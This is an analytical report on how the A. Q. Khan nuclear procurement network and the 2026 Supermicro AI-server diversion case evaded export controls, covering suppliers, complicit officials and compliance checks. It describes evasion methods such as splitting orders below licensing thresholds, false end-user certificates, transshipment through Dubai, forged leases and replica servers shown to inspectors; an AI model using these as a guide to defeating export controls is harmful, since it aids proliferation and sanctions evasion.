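The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London research institute, catalogued 15 procurement methods in its dossier *Nuclear Black Markets* (2007). The dossier's editor, Fitzpatrick (2007), summarised them for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks*. He explained that when governments tightened controls in the late 1970s, Pakistan stopped trying to buy complete units. It bought individual components instead and set up its own workshops to make as many parts as it could. It also imported unfinished pieces, which the controls did not necessarily cover.

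Pakistan often sent two or three agents after the same item, so that one refusal did not matter much. Its buyers sometimes hid the item they needed in a long list of things they did not need. They also often paid up to 50 percent above the market price, which may have discouraged questions.

Fitzpatrick's examples of orders kept below a numerical limit come from outside the Khan network. Iraq often placed several orders for the same goods, each too small to trigger controls. Alfred Hempel, a German trader who supplied India, often sent heavy water, a nuclear material, in consignments just under the weight at which exporters had to notify the authorities. Khan's suppliers mainly split their orders by part, and later also by country.

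The network took this practice furthest in filling Libya's order, which grew out of talks that began in 1997. Albright and Hinderstein, in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (2005), count about half a dozen key workshops in Africa, Asia and the Middle East. Each typically imported the metal or equipment it needed, made its own part and sent it under a false end-user certificate to Dubai, where the goods were repackaged and sent on to Libya. An official in the workshop's country would have seen a modest sale to a trading company in the United Arab Emirates. A false purpose therefore usually came with a false buyer, because telling the government that a Libyan ministry wanted parts for the oil industry would have invited a closer look.

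The network also chose countries with weak export laws for its workshops and transshipment centres, and in some of them its activities broke no law, according to *Nuclear Black Markets*, Fitzpatrick's (2007) testimony to the US Congress on the dossier. He described the trade as more often "shades of grey" than black.

### Why a part can pass when the machine would fail

A complete uranium centrifuge has essentially one use and is on nuclear control lists, so an exporter would have to either apply for a licence or disguise a very unusual machine. A flange or an outer casing, however, is only a shaped piece of metal. The lists can cover the few parts that only a centrifuge needs, and some of the special materials, but covering every ring and bracket would mean requiring licences for a large share of ordinary engineering goods.

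That leaves only the catch-all controls, and by then the buyer has declared an innocent end use. Inspecting the goods will confirm everything else on the form, and even an expert may not be able to tell what the part is for.

After a cargo of centrifuge parts bound for Libya was seized in October 2003, Malaysian police tested this by showing photographs of the parts to specialists at the country's nuclear regulator and its nuclear research institute. The specialists found it difficult to say for certain that the parts belonged to a centrifuge. "These parts could easily be fitted into many industrial or home components," the regulator wrote, and it would need to know much more about the assembly to be sure.

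That opinion probably overstates how innocent the goods looked. The specialists had only photographs, and their government was keen to clear the Malaysian company that had made the parts. The police inventory lists nine kinds of part, including 2,208 each of three kinds, which suggests that those three were pieces of a single type of machine. A licensing officer who saw an order for only one kind of part could not have noticed the matching quantities.

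A catch-all control can work if the authorities already suspect the customer. In August 2001 the Dutch economics minister ruled that a consignment of rubber sealing rings would need a licence if it was going to Pakistan, and a few months later issued a similar order for bearings. Both orders appear in Rechtbank Alkmaar (2005), the judgment of a Dutch district court against a former employee of Henk Slebos, one of Khan's main suppliers. The court convicted the former employee of exporting goods without licences to an institute in Pakistan with known ties to Khan's laboratory. Nothing about a sealing ring would have alerted a customs officer, so the ministry presumably acted because it knew, or guessed, who was buying.

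### Suppliers who admitted knowing

Slebos had studied metallurgy with Khan at Delft. In 1974 he became commercial director of a Dutch metalworking company that did work for UCN, which put him inside Urenco's supply chain too. His former boss, Nico Zondag, recalls in Slijper's *Project Butter Factory* (2007) that UCN's managers complained three times that Slebos was too curious and kept appearing where he wasn't supposed to be, and that the company dismissed him in 1976. Slebos then set up his own business and became a regular supplier to Khan. Zondag said that Slebos later urged him to join in and make a lot of money.

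In testimony for a trial that ended in 1985, Slebos acknowledged the enrichment but gave it a civilian purpose. He said Khan had asked him early in 1977 for goods for a laboratory that would enrich fuel for a reactor in Karachi, and that he had supplied the project ever since. *Sentence for key AQ Khan middleman* (2009), by the Dutch pressure group Campagne tegen Wapenhandel, reports that he has also admitted wilfully contributing to Pakistan's bomb. According to Slijper, Slebos used front companies in Europe, the Gulf and Pakistan and concealed the contents and destinations of consignments. His best-known conviction, in 2005, required less proof of deceit. *Key Khan network middleman convicted* (Slijper, 2005) explains that it concerned five unlicensed shipments of goods such as bearings, graphite and pressure gauges. An appeal court also found against him in 2009.

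The South African suppliers are the best documented, because two of them pleaded guilty and a third gave evidence. Gerhard Wisser was managing director of Krisch Engineering, near Johannesburg, and Daniel Geiges was its design director. Johan Meyer owned a factory called Tradefin. Meyer had worked in apartheid South Africa's enrichment programme, and prosecutors said the other two had worked on the country's nuclear programme. All three were unlikely to mistake enrichment equipment for ordinary pipework.

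The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* (2004) reconstructs the Libyan order from court papers and police statements. Over dinner in Dubai in 1999, the businessman B.S.A. Tahir asked Wisser whether his company could make "certain pipe work systems", and said they were for a refinery in the Emirates. "I couldn't quite believe it, but left it at that," Wisser told police. He was going through a costly divorce, and the finder's fee was $1 million. Wisser took the job to Meyer and lent him Geiges to improve the drawings. Tahir refused to meet Meyer, and nobody told Meyer where the finished plant would go.

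After their arrest in 2004, Wisser and Geiges said they had thought the system was a water-purification plant. A magistrate found that their explanations lacked "the ring of truth". According to the Mail & Guardian's *SA's nuclear bazaar* (2006), the charge sheet alleged that the export papers included a fake contract for water-treatment plants in Jordan, signed by a "Professor Tahir". Meyer, who gave evidence in return for having charges dropped, swore that he had known the system was for a nuclear plant. His lawyer said Meyer did not know which country it was for and had built it in an open part of the factory where any visitor could see it. Wisser pleaded guilty to seven counts in September 2007, and Geiges admitted five charges the following February, according to Expatica (2008).

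Wisser's plea also covered earlier work for Pakistan, including fraud against a supplier. The National Prosecuting Authority (2007) lists two counts of forging order forms in 1995 to obtain vacuum equipment from Leybold Heraeus, a German manufacturer. Fitzpatrick describes what appears to be the same episode from court documents. Two members of the network in South Africa took earlier, genuine orders from an innocent local company and changed the equipment listed on them, so the orders appeared to the German supplier to come from a real South African company. The goods went to South Africa and then on to Dubai.

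Tahir was a Sri Lankan who ran a family computer business in Dubai. He met Khan after 1985 by selling air conditioning to Khan's laboratory. He told Malaysian police that he had arranged a shipment of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran in the mid-1990s and had accompanied Khan to meetings with Libyan officials. Albright and Hinderstein call him the chief organiser and "money man" of the foreign sales. He was the source of both the refinery story that Wisser heard and the oil-and-gas story that SCOPE's staff in Malaysia believed. He had not stood trial by March 2006. Much of the case against other suppliers rests on what he told police, and he had a motive to spread the blame.

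Tahir said that Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer, had dealt with Khan since the 1980s. Tinner allegedly had parts made at several European companies and sent to Dubai, without holding any stock himself. His son Marco owned a trading company that supplied machine tools for the Malaysian factory where another son, Urs, worked. Dawn's *Swiss nuke smugglers who aided CIA avoid more jail* (2012) reports that all three, who had helped the CIA, were to accept the charges against them under a Swiss plea bargain.

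### Suppliers who denied it, and the many who never knew

Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer, worked for Leybold Heraeus in the 1970s and early 1980s. The Los Angeles Times reported that he acknowledged supplying vacuum pumps and other equipment to Pakistan in the 1980s. He denied the charges against him, which concerned Libya. Tahir told police that Lerch had tried to obtain pipes for the Libyan project in South Africa, and Wisser said that Lerch was to examine the drawings before they went to the workshop. These accusations concern technical advice and finding suppliers, and do not include a false declaration in Lerch's own name. The Mail & Guardian's *Progress in Wisser nuke trial* (2007) reports that his first German trial stopped in 2006 over whether the court could admit some of the evidence.

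Peter Griffin, a British engineer, set up Gulf Technical Industries in Dubai, which his son later ran. Fitzpatrick describes Griffin as a regular supplier to Khan for 25 years who boasts that his shipments complied with the export controls in force at the time. That may well be true, but goods that the controls allowed could still have been meant for a nuclear programme. Tahir alleged that Griffin had also planned a workshop in Libya to make centrifuge parts and supplied a lathe for it. Both Griffins denied any dealings with Libya or with nuclear equipment, and neither had faced charges by November 2004.

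Besides these organisers, the network included a much larger group of ordinary manufacturers and traders. Fitzpatrick counts at least 30 foreign companies and middlemen who did deals with Khan, while a foreword to Slijper's study puts the number of companies at perhaps a thousand. The larger figure must include many that sold a single item to a front company. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Parsing Hype* (2010), Albright told a conference that most of the companies had contributed unwittingly and that Khan had manipulated them. In his book, he writes that many suppliers were glad to help for a fat profit. The two statements are compatible if the first covers every firm in the chain and the second covers those that dealt directly with Khan or his agents. Malaysian police similarly thought that the knowing suppliers were mostly Europeans who had dealt with Khan since the 1980s, and that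 others had been misled because their parts resembled equipment for oil drilling or water treatment.

### SCOPE and the oil-and-gas order

Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, made parts for cars and the petroleum industry at a factory in Shah Alam, near Kuala Lumpur, with about 30 permanent staff. The fullest account of its role is the Malaysian police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police in Relation to Investigation* (2004), which draws on company records, interviews with staff and Tahir's statements.

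Tahir had first planned to make the parts in Turkey, but in 2001 he brought SCOPE a business plan for producing petroleum and gas components, which the staff understood to be for Dubai. The order was unremarkable for a company in that line of work. It was worth about 13 million ringgit, and SCOPE's records list 14 types of component. The staff could not have assembled them into a working machine.

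The network also needed someone in the factory who knew what the parts were. In April 2002 SCOPE made Urs Tinner its full-time technical consultant on Tahir's recommendation. He imported and installed the machine tools, several of which came through his father or his brother. Staff told the police that he took back each drawing when a component was finished and erased the copies on the factory's computer. The staff accepted his explanation that he was protecting trade secrets. When he left in October 2003, he took his personnel file and the hard disk from his computer.

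SCOPE sent the finished parts to Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003. The police found that all four went to Aryash Trading Company. They also found an August 2002 delivery note addressed to Gulf Technical Industries, but Tinner had that consignment redirected to a third Dubai company. The police found no document showing an export from SCOPE to Libya. According to a press account quoted by OODA Loop (2004), the last cargo was labelled "used machinery" in Dubai before it was loaded onto the BBC China, where investigators found it. The parts were still in wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo.

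The police concluded that SCOPE's managers had not known what they were making and had broken no Malaysian law. The second finding is easy to accept, because the police also said that the country's atomic energy law did not control such parts. The first is plausible too. Albright and Hinderstein also thought that the owners seemed unaware, and people who knew they were supplying a secret weapons programme would be unlikely to ship the goods in boxes marked with the company's name. But no court has tested whether the managers knew, and Dawn's *Malaysia to investigate N-related supply* (2004) noted that the police were investigating a company controlled by the prime minister's son. The opposition leader Lim Kit Siang called for an all-party inquiry, arguing that only an independent investigation could make the exoneration credible (Lim, 2004).

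The supplier's invoices also make some of the police findings look weaker. The police had said that the 300 tonnes of aluminium they traced were not controlled and so gave the staff no reason for concern. But the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), the research group that Albright heads, obtained hundreds of documents from Bikar Metal Asia, the Singapore company that sold SCOPE its aluminium. ISIS's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010) includes a June 2002 invoice to Tinner at SCOPE that lists tubes of a stronger alloy, which appears on dual-use control lists and usually needs a licence. The police may have been right about the metal they listed, but Tinner also ordered other metal through the company.

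ISIS says that another Malaysian company, near SCOPE, made those tubes into the rotating part of a centrifuge. The police did not mention that company in their account. They had stressed that the seized cargo contained no such parts and that SCOPE was unable to make them. The invoices also put Tinner at the centre of the buying earlier than the police did. A delivery note from November 2001 names him as the contact for SCOPE's predecessor company, five months before he became its consultant.

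## Officials who took part or looked away

Toshiba Machine's false application worked because officials at MITI believed it. Khan's network didn't always have to deceive the state, because some people in government already knew part of what it was doing. Some may have taken money to let it continue. Others may have been carrying out government policy, which they would have disobeyed by refusing the export. Officials in the Netherlands, the United States and Switzerland are said to have avoided acting in order to protect an intelligence operation or an alliance.

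### What Pakistan's government knew

On 4 February 2004 Khan said on Pakistani television that he had passed on nuclear technology and that the government had never authorised it. President Pervez Musharraf, who also headed the army, pardoned him the next day, citing Khan's service in making Pakistan a nuclear power. Musharraf called Khan his hero and ruled out an independent inquiry. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan aided Iran*, Pakistan afterwards let only its own military question him.

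Khan retracted his confession in interviews in 2008, saying he had not made it of his own free will and others had handed him the text. He also said that the army had supervised a shipment of centrifuges to North Korea in 2000 and that Musharraf must have known about it, which Musharraf's spokesman denied. Neither version is strong evidence, because Khan was under the army's control when he made the confession that cleared it, and his retraction shifted the blame from himself to the army.

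Outside researchers have mostly concluded that Pakistan's complicity in the Khan network's deals varied by customer. John Chipman, the director of the IISS, said it ranged from state authorisation to almost none when he presented the institute's dossier on the network. As Dawn reported his remarks, the state authorised and paid for Khan's purchases for Pakistan's own programme, though Khan had great freedom in making them. Chipman described the sales to Libya as almost entirely private business. He thought a 1990 offer to Iraq was probably private too, but said there was too little information to be sure.

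Official involvement in the transfers to Iran and North Korea is less clear. A book reviewed in Open's *The Paradoxical State* divides the Iranian dealings into two periods. In the late 1980s the army chief, General Aslam Beg, and like-minded others thought Pakistan would benefit if other Muslim countries had nuclear weapons. By the mid-1990s Pakistan and Iran were backing opposite sides in Afghanistan, and the book attributes the later transfers to Khan alone, saying his fame let him move drawings and equipment without the army's approval. Beg has denied authorising any transfer.

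The same book treats the 1994 North Korean deal as a barter, arranged by the Pakistani state and military, in which Pakistan received missiles. Robert Nelson, a physicist quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *NONPROLIFERATION*, also describes an exchange of nuclear technology for missile technology. The missiles are a good reason to suspect the state, because a scientist selling for himself would want money, and only a government has much use for ballistic missiles. But some ministers could have known about the missiles without knowing what Pakistan gave in return.

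The physical evidence suggests that some officials helped even with deals that look private. The army guarded Khan's laboratory, and the used centrifuges that Tahir said he had shipped to Iran came from Pakistan, so somebody had to let them out of the country. That could have been a general following a policy, or a guard or customs officer who assumed that Khan, a national hero, had permission.

The Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons* (2016) lists improvements that Pakistani and American officials say Pakistan has made since 2004, including stronger export control laws and better personnel security. These measures would make it harder for another scientist to sell nuclear technology on his own, but they would do little to stop a transfer that the country's leaders wanted, because those leaders control the licensing office.

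### The alleged North Korean payments

The main evidence that Pakistani officers profited personally is a one-page letter that Khan gave to Simon Henderson, a British journalist. The Washington Post reported on it in July 2011. The letter is dated 15 July 1998, marked "Secret", and apparently signed by Jon Byong Ho, a secretary of North Korea's ruling party. Arms Control Wonk's *Memo from Jon Byong Ho* (2011) describes Jon as the country's most senior manager of missile and nuclear trade.

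North Korean Economy Watch's *A.Q. Kahn claims Pakistan military sold nuclear technology to the DPRK* reproduces an extract whose writer says that $3 million has "already been paid" to one Pakistani military official and that a second has received half a million dollars and some jewellery. He asks Khan to give "the agreed documents, components, etc." to a North Korean diplomat, who will send them to North Korea on the plane that brings missile components to Pakistan. The Post identified the first official as General Jehangir Karamat, then the army chief, and the second as General Zulfiqar Khan.

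Karamat said the letter was untrue. Zulfiqar Khan told Reuters that he had not read the story "but of course it is wrong", and a foreign ministry spokeswoman called it baseless and preposterous, according to Dawn. North Korea did not respond to the Post's questions.

Western intelligence officials told the Post that they believed the letter was genuine, citing the signature and details that matched classified information not previously made public. The details show that the writer knew about the deal, but Khan knew about it too and could have included them in a letter he invented. The signature is better evidence, although no forensic examination has been published.

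The letter's history adds to the doubt. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that Henderson received it sometime after Khan's arrest in 2004 and gave it to the Post only in 2011, saying he lacked the resources to authenticate it. American officials said they had not seen it before. Its only source was therefore Khan, who was trying to show that his superiors shared the blame.

Even if the letter is genuine, it does not prove the bribery. Khan says he delivered North Korean money to one of the generals himself, so Jon may have known only what he had sent and what Khan told him. No court has examined the allegation. If it is true, both explanations for the North Korean deal could be correct, since officers could have taken money for approving a trade that the state wanted anyway.

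### Why the Dutch did not arrest Khan

In August 2005 Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said on the radio programme Argos that the CIA had asked the Netherlands not to detain Khan. Lubbers was economics minister in 1975, when he learned that Khan was suspected of stealing enrichment secrets. Expatica's *CIA asked us to let nuclear spy go* (2005) reports him saying that the Dutch authorities refrained from detaining Khan in 1975 and again in 1986 because the CIA wanted to learn more about his activities. Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request* quotes him summarising the American position as "give us all the information but do not hold that man."

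There was some reason to watch Khan rather than arrest him in 1975. He was one engineer asking odd questions, and an arrest would have ended any chance of finding out who had sent him and which firms were helping. But watching him could work only if the Americans or the Dutch stepped in before he delivered anything important, and he was back in Pakistan by the end of that year.

Lubbers was in a position to know, but he was speaking thirty years after the first decision and produced no documents to support his account. He also had a reason to stress the American role, because his own ministry had been responsible for the Dutch side of Urenco's security. Rediff quoted the US State Department's deputy spokesman as saying that the account concerned intelligence matters long in the past and that he had nothing to say about them.

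Frits Veerman, Khan's former colleague, also warned the Dutch security service. The Dutch Socialist Party's *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb* (2016) cites Lubbers for the claim that the service already knew and had received the CIA's request. If so, even strong evidence from Veerman could not have changed the outcome.

A Dutch court eventually convicted Khan in 1983 and sentenced him to four years for trying to obtain secret information by letter after he had left. An appeal court set the conviction aside in 1985 because the authorities had not properly served him with the summons. The ruling did not clear him of the conduct, and prosecutors could in principle have started again. Lubbers's remark about 1986 would fit a decision not to do so, but it does not explain the faulty summons, which may have been just a mistake.

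### Richard Barlow and the US Congress

By the mid-1980s the United States had another reason to be lenient with Pakistan, because it was supplying Afghan fighters against the Soviet army through the country. Congress had passed the Solarz amendment, which required the president to cut off aid to any country whose government or agents illegally tried to obtain American goods for a nuclear weapons programme, though the president could waive the cut-off. Officials who wanted aid to Pakistan to continue therefore had a stake in how Congress understood any smuggling case.

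In July 1987, American agents arrested Arshad Pervez, a Pakistani-born Canadian, for trying to buy special steel and other material for Pakistan's enrichment programme. Richard Barlow, a CIA analyst who had helped to set up the operation, then testified at a closed hearing that Representative Stephen Solarz had called. Barlow told the members that Pervez and his associate, a retired brigadier named Inam ul-Haq, were working for Pakistan's government. By his account, a senior intelligence officer had told them that this was unclear.

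According to Dawn, Barlow says that officials tried to undercut this testimony and have him fired. He names the CIA directorate that ran the Afghan war, the State Department's regional office and the intelligence officer who had been briefing Congress. In an interview carried by the Lokmat Times, he makes the more serious accusation that State Department officials warned Pakistan that Haq was about to be arrested. If they did, they went beyond declining to act on what they knew and helped a suspect escape their own government's investigators.

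Nobody has proved the tip-off in court, but the general pattern Barlow describes has more support. A court convicted Pervez. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, Kenneth Adelman, the head of the US arms control agency, wanted Reagan to invoke the amendment, but Reagan refused and kept aid flowing for reasons of "national security". Dawn reports that Reagan did invoke the amendment, for the first and only time, but immediately used the waiver to cancel its effect. In both accounts, Pakistan kept its aid.

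Reagan's waiver was lawful, and he gave his reason openly. When Congress wrote the law, it accepted that a president might put another interest first. Misleading Congress about the facts would be different, because members could not judge the president's choice without knowing what Pakistan had done. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Barlow lost his security clearances after trying to alert Congress, and that the government invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence from a court. It also says later findings corroborated his allegations that Pakistan had committed violations and that officials had tried to conceal them.

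### The Swiss government and the Tinner files

The Swiss decisions are the best documented, because a parliamentary committee with access to secret papers investigated them. Federal prosecutors opened a criminal case against Urs and Marco Tinner in October 2004 and later added their father. In spring 2006, IAEA experts found plans for nuclear weapons among the seized files. On 14 November 2007, the Federal Council, the Swiss cabinet, ordered the destruction of everything seized from the family, although the case was still open.

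The cabinet had already narrowed the case that August by refusing to let prosecutors pursue the Tinners and American intelligence agents for illegal acts on behalf of a foreign state, charges that need the government's permission. The Swiss Parliament's *Affaire Tinner* traces the prosecutors' request to June 2003, when six American agents went through the files at a Tinner home and copied all the electronic data. The justice ministry believed that this had violated Swiss sovereignty, but it advised the cabinet to refuse because a prosecution would draw attention to the sensitive documents and the agents had helped to stop Libya's weapons programme. The foreign minister added that prosecuting would badly damage relations with Washington.

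American officials had pressed for this result. During a visit to Bern in late 2006, a delegation asked the Swiss not to reveal or prosecute the Tinners' work for American intelligence. But the justice minister, Christoph Blocher, had already decided in March 2004 to propose refusing permission, seven months before there was a criminal case.

The defence minister also opposed a prosecution. In his letter to Blocher, he admitted that the Swiss authorities had known for almost thirty years that people and companies in the country were working for Khan's network. He called the Swiss services' failings serious and complained that the domestic intelligence service's apparent lack of interest in working with foreign agencies had encouraged those agencies to act alone.

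When the destruction became public in May 2008, President Pascal Couchepin said that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty did not allow Switzerland to keep the weapon plans and that terrorists might obtain them, according to Swissinfo. Those reasons applied to the plans. The justice ministry had given the cabinet four further reasons for destroying the rest:

- Sorting the files would take a lot of work and might miss something.
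- More experts would have to see the secret material.
- Switzerland still could not be certain that it was complying with the treaty.
- The United States thought that the enrichment documents were dangerous too.

The ministry also warned that the prosecutors would have almost no evidence left and would have to drop the case.

The parliamentary committee accepted that the plans were dangerous, but in the Swiss Parliament's *Affaire Tinner* (2009) it called the order to destroy the whole file disproportionate. It noted that the cabinet had considered the security risk only sixteen months after the justice ministry learned of the plans, with no serious alarm in the meantime. Washington had also offered to hold the sensitive papers and give Swiss prosecutors access to them, but the cabinet never discussed the offer. The cabinet replied in the Swiss Federal Council's *Affaire Tinner* (2009) that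 the committee's facts confirmed it had acted lawfully.

Both the attorney general and the IAEA asked for a delay in destroying the files. The IAEA wanted the business papers because they might identify undiscovered members of the network. The cabinet gave the IAEA a few months with about 20 binders, after American representatives had checked the selection, and had most of the remaining files destroyed in February 2008. That July, the head of the federal police office forbade the judicial police to help the investigating magistrate look for copies elsewhere.

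In December 2008 a prosecutor came across 39 binders of forgotten copies in his own office's archive, including some of the weapon plans. The Swiss Parliament's *Rapport annuel 2009 des Commissions de gestion* (2010) describes the dispute that followed. The treaty argument weakened when the IAEA advised that a state without nuclear weapons could hold such plans for a prosecution if it strictly limited access, and that no treaty forbade it to hold the enrichment documents. The cabinet still ordered 103 pages of plans destroyed. In July 2009 the magistrate, helped by cantonal officers, searched federal police premises and took a safe that he thought held the keys to the files.

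The handling of Binder 10, which concerned the Tinners' work with the American intelligence services, suggests that officials wanted to keep that work secret for reasons other than the danger of the plans. The justice ministry wanted to withhold the binder from the magistrate, arguing that it was no longer part of the case once the cabinet had refused permission to prosecute that work. The committee disagreed, because the papers could still be evidence of other offences. The committee also had trouble getting access to the binder, although it had an absolute legal right to see it.

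Swissinfo reports that the cabinet eventually postponed destroying the copies until the courts had finished with the Tinners. The prosecution continued and ended in the plea bargain. No one can say what the IAEA might have learned about other suppliers from the papers destroyed in 2008.

### Have prosecutors charged any official in the AI chip cases?

As of 8 December 2026, no charge against a government official in the AI chip cases is publicly known. The known defendants work in business. Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August, including a senior Nvidia manager and Supermicro employees, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). The defendant in the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) owns a technology company. In December, American prosecutors added Shuwei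 Sam Shao, who owns and runs companies, to the Supermicro case, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

This is weak evidence that no official was involved. Investigators usually start from a company's orders and messages, which may not mention a customs officer who took a bribe to let a crate through. Many of the servers allegedly passed through other countries, where American prosecutors can't easily investigate officials. An official who acted on government orders, or who didn't act because an intelligence service asked him not to, might have committed no crime in his own country. The Khan affair also suggests it is too early to tell, since Lubbers spoke thirty years after the first Dutch decision and the North Korean letter became public only after thirteen years.

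The Supermicro case offers some evidence against complicity by American inspectors. Prosecutors allege that the defendants used replica servers to get past American inspections after the real ones had gone to China. If that is true, the defendants probably expected the inspectors to be honest, since they would hardly have needed replicas if they had bribed them. The allegation has no bearing on whether customs staff in the countries along the route were honest.

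## Inventing the buyer and staging the inspection: the Supermicro case

In the scheme prosecutors describe, the replica servers came late, to hide that the real ones were missing. First, somebody had to persuade Supermicro, a San Jose company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, to ship the real ones. Prosecutors say one of the company's own founders was behind this. The alleged lie was about who was buying the servers. Nothing in the charges suggests that he or anyone else misdescribed the machines themselves, as Toshiba Machine had done.

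The indictment, unsealed in Manhattan federal court on 19 March 2026, charges three men. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Supermicro in 1993 and was its senior vice president of business development and a board member. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang worked in its Taiwan office, as a general manager according to prosecutors and a sales manager according to Supermicro. Prosecutors call Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun a third-party broker and "fixer", but Supermicro called him a contractor, which suggests he had closer ties to the company than an ordinary middleman.

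No trial has yet tested the indictment's account of how the scheme worked, though Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang had still not appeared in court that month, according to *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). In December prosecutors added a fourth defendant, Shuwei Sam Shao, to the case.

### The route of an order

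The Justice Department alleges that Liaw and Chang dealt closely with brokers whose customers were in China, and then told executives at a company in Southeast Asia to order the servers. The company, which the indictment calls Company-1, sent Supermicro a purchase order for servers that were supposedly for its own use.

Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States. It then shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in Southeast Asia. Company-1 allegedly used a logistics firm to repack the servers in unmarked boxes and send them to China. Throughout, the defendants, the brokers and Company-1's executives used encrypted messaging apps to discuss how many servers to order and where in China to send them.

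The servers contained Nvidia's B200, H100 and H200 chips, which required a licence for export to China or Hong Kong. Neither the defendants nor Supermicro had one. Liaw's messages about one order suggest that sales to Company-1 needed no licence at first. *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* (Gerut, 2026) quotes several of these messages from the indictment.

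In January 2025 the US government announced further chip restrictions, due to begin on 13 May. (Gerut attributes the restrictions to the Trump administration, but the description fits the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule.) Liaw texted an executive at Company-1, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" A few days later he wrote that Supermicro could ship "all your 512 x B200 by Feb". His hurry makes sense if the new rule would have required a licence for sales to Company-1, because BIS would then have reviewed the buyer. But a salesman who believed Company-1 was a genuine customer would also have had good reason to hurry.

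The Justice Department says Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors give a figure for the diversion in only one period, late April to mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth of US-assembled servers went to China. That is about a fifth of the two-year total in roughly three weeks, around the time of the deadline that worried Liaw.

Prosecutors allege that Company-1 made all $2.5 billion of these purchases at the defendants' direction, but when they announced the charges they did not state how much of the rest reached China. News reports often describe the whole amount as diverted. The FBI's description also varies. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* quotes an FBI official as saying "hundreds of servers", while the New York prosecutors' release quotes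 the same official as saying "significant quantities".

Company-1's orders grew quickly. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, dates the start of the conspiracy to around October 2023. By the last quarter of Supermicro's 2024 fiscal year, Company-1 was already its eleventh-ranked customer, with about $99.7 million in revenue that quarter, according to CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*. Two years of buying at that rate would total only about $800 million, so many of the other orders must have been far larger. Gerut gives $99.7 million as the figure for the whole fiscal year, which would make the growth even steeper.

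### The company in the middle

Prosecutors did not name Company-1 in the indictment. In May 2026 Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, identified it as OBON Corp, a Bangkok firm. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Star's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). OBON builds AI infrastructure and has been a public partner in Thailand's national AI strategy, as The Next Web's *The Thai end of the Supermicro chip-smuggling case has a name* (2026) reports. A Thai government spokesperson declined to comment.

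If Bloomberg's sources are right, the pass-through company was much more convincing than a newly registered shell. A compliance officer who looked it up would have found a firm with a part in a national AI plan, which is a believable reason to order many servers.

Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) also names the Chinese technology group Alibaba as one of several end customers. Alibaba denied any business relationship with Supermicro, OBON or the brokers, according to domain-b's *US probes Nvidia chip smuggling via Thailand; Alibaba denies links*. Both identifications come from unnamed sources.

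The Star's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) points out that OBON's alleged role raises questions about both Nvidia's and Supermicro's checks on large sales. Nvidia told CRN that strict compliance was a top priority and that it worked closely with customers and the government. But Nvidia was one step further from the buyer than Supermicro, whose own executive allegedly vouched for Company-1.

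### Supermicro's checks before shipment

A customer that wanted a large number of these servers needed an allocation, a quantity that Supermicro agreed to reserve for it. Supermicro's staff had to approve allocations, and they wanted to know whether Company-1 was the end user. According to the passages of the indictment that CRN quotes, the defendants and Company-1's executives prepared false documents and records to make it appear that it was.

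These papers served the same purpose as an end-use statement, but they went to the manufacturer instead of the government. If the sales needed no licence, Supermicro itself carried out the main check on the buyer before the servers left, and a senior vice president and a manager in Taiwan allegedly helped defeat it.

The compliance team nevertheless put holds on shipments and started audits as Company-1's purchases increased, according to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, which summarises the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly took steps to get the holds lifted. When questions came up about the purchases, the defendants allegedly used encrypted apps to exchange draft answers containing false information. Prosecutors also allege that they pressured certain members of the compliance team to authorise shipments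 despite those questions.

The team did ask about the red flags, but it had to judge answers that the defendants had allegedly drafted. It was also holding up sales for Liaw, a founder of the company. He had left Supermicro after an accounting scandal in 2018, returned as an adviser in 2021, became a senior executive again in 2022 and rejoined the board in December 2023.

The published accounts of the indictment do not describe the pressure in detail. It might have been a threat, or just the impatient calls about a late delivery that salespeople make in any company. Someone who gave way to such calls would not necessarily have known of anything illegal.

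Another check concerned Company-1's data-centre capacity. AI servers need a lot of power and cooling, so a company that buys more of them than it can house is probably buying for someone else. Prosecutors allege that Chang helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough capacity for its purchases. A reviewer at a desk could see the leases, but someone had to visit the site to find out whether the space existed.

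### Two company audits

Supermicro was already in trouble when its compliance team started an audit in late 2024. Its outside accountants, EY, had resigned in October, the Justice Department was investigating it over accounting allegations, and it risked losing its Nasdaq listing. According to Gerut's account of the indictment, Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor employed by Supermicro to carry out the inspection. Nonproarchive adds that he worked with Company-1's executives to manage access during audits. If this is true, the defendants had little need to fool the auditor, because they had chosen one who would not inspect closely.

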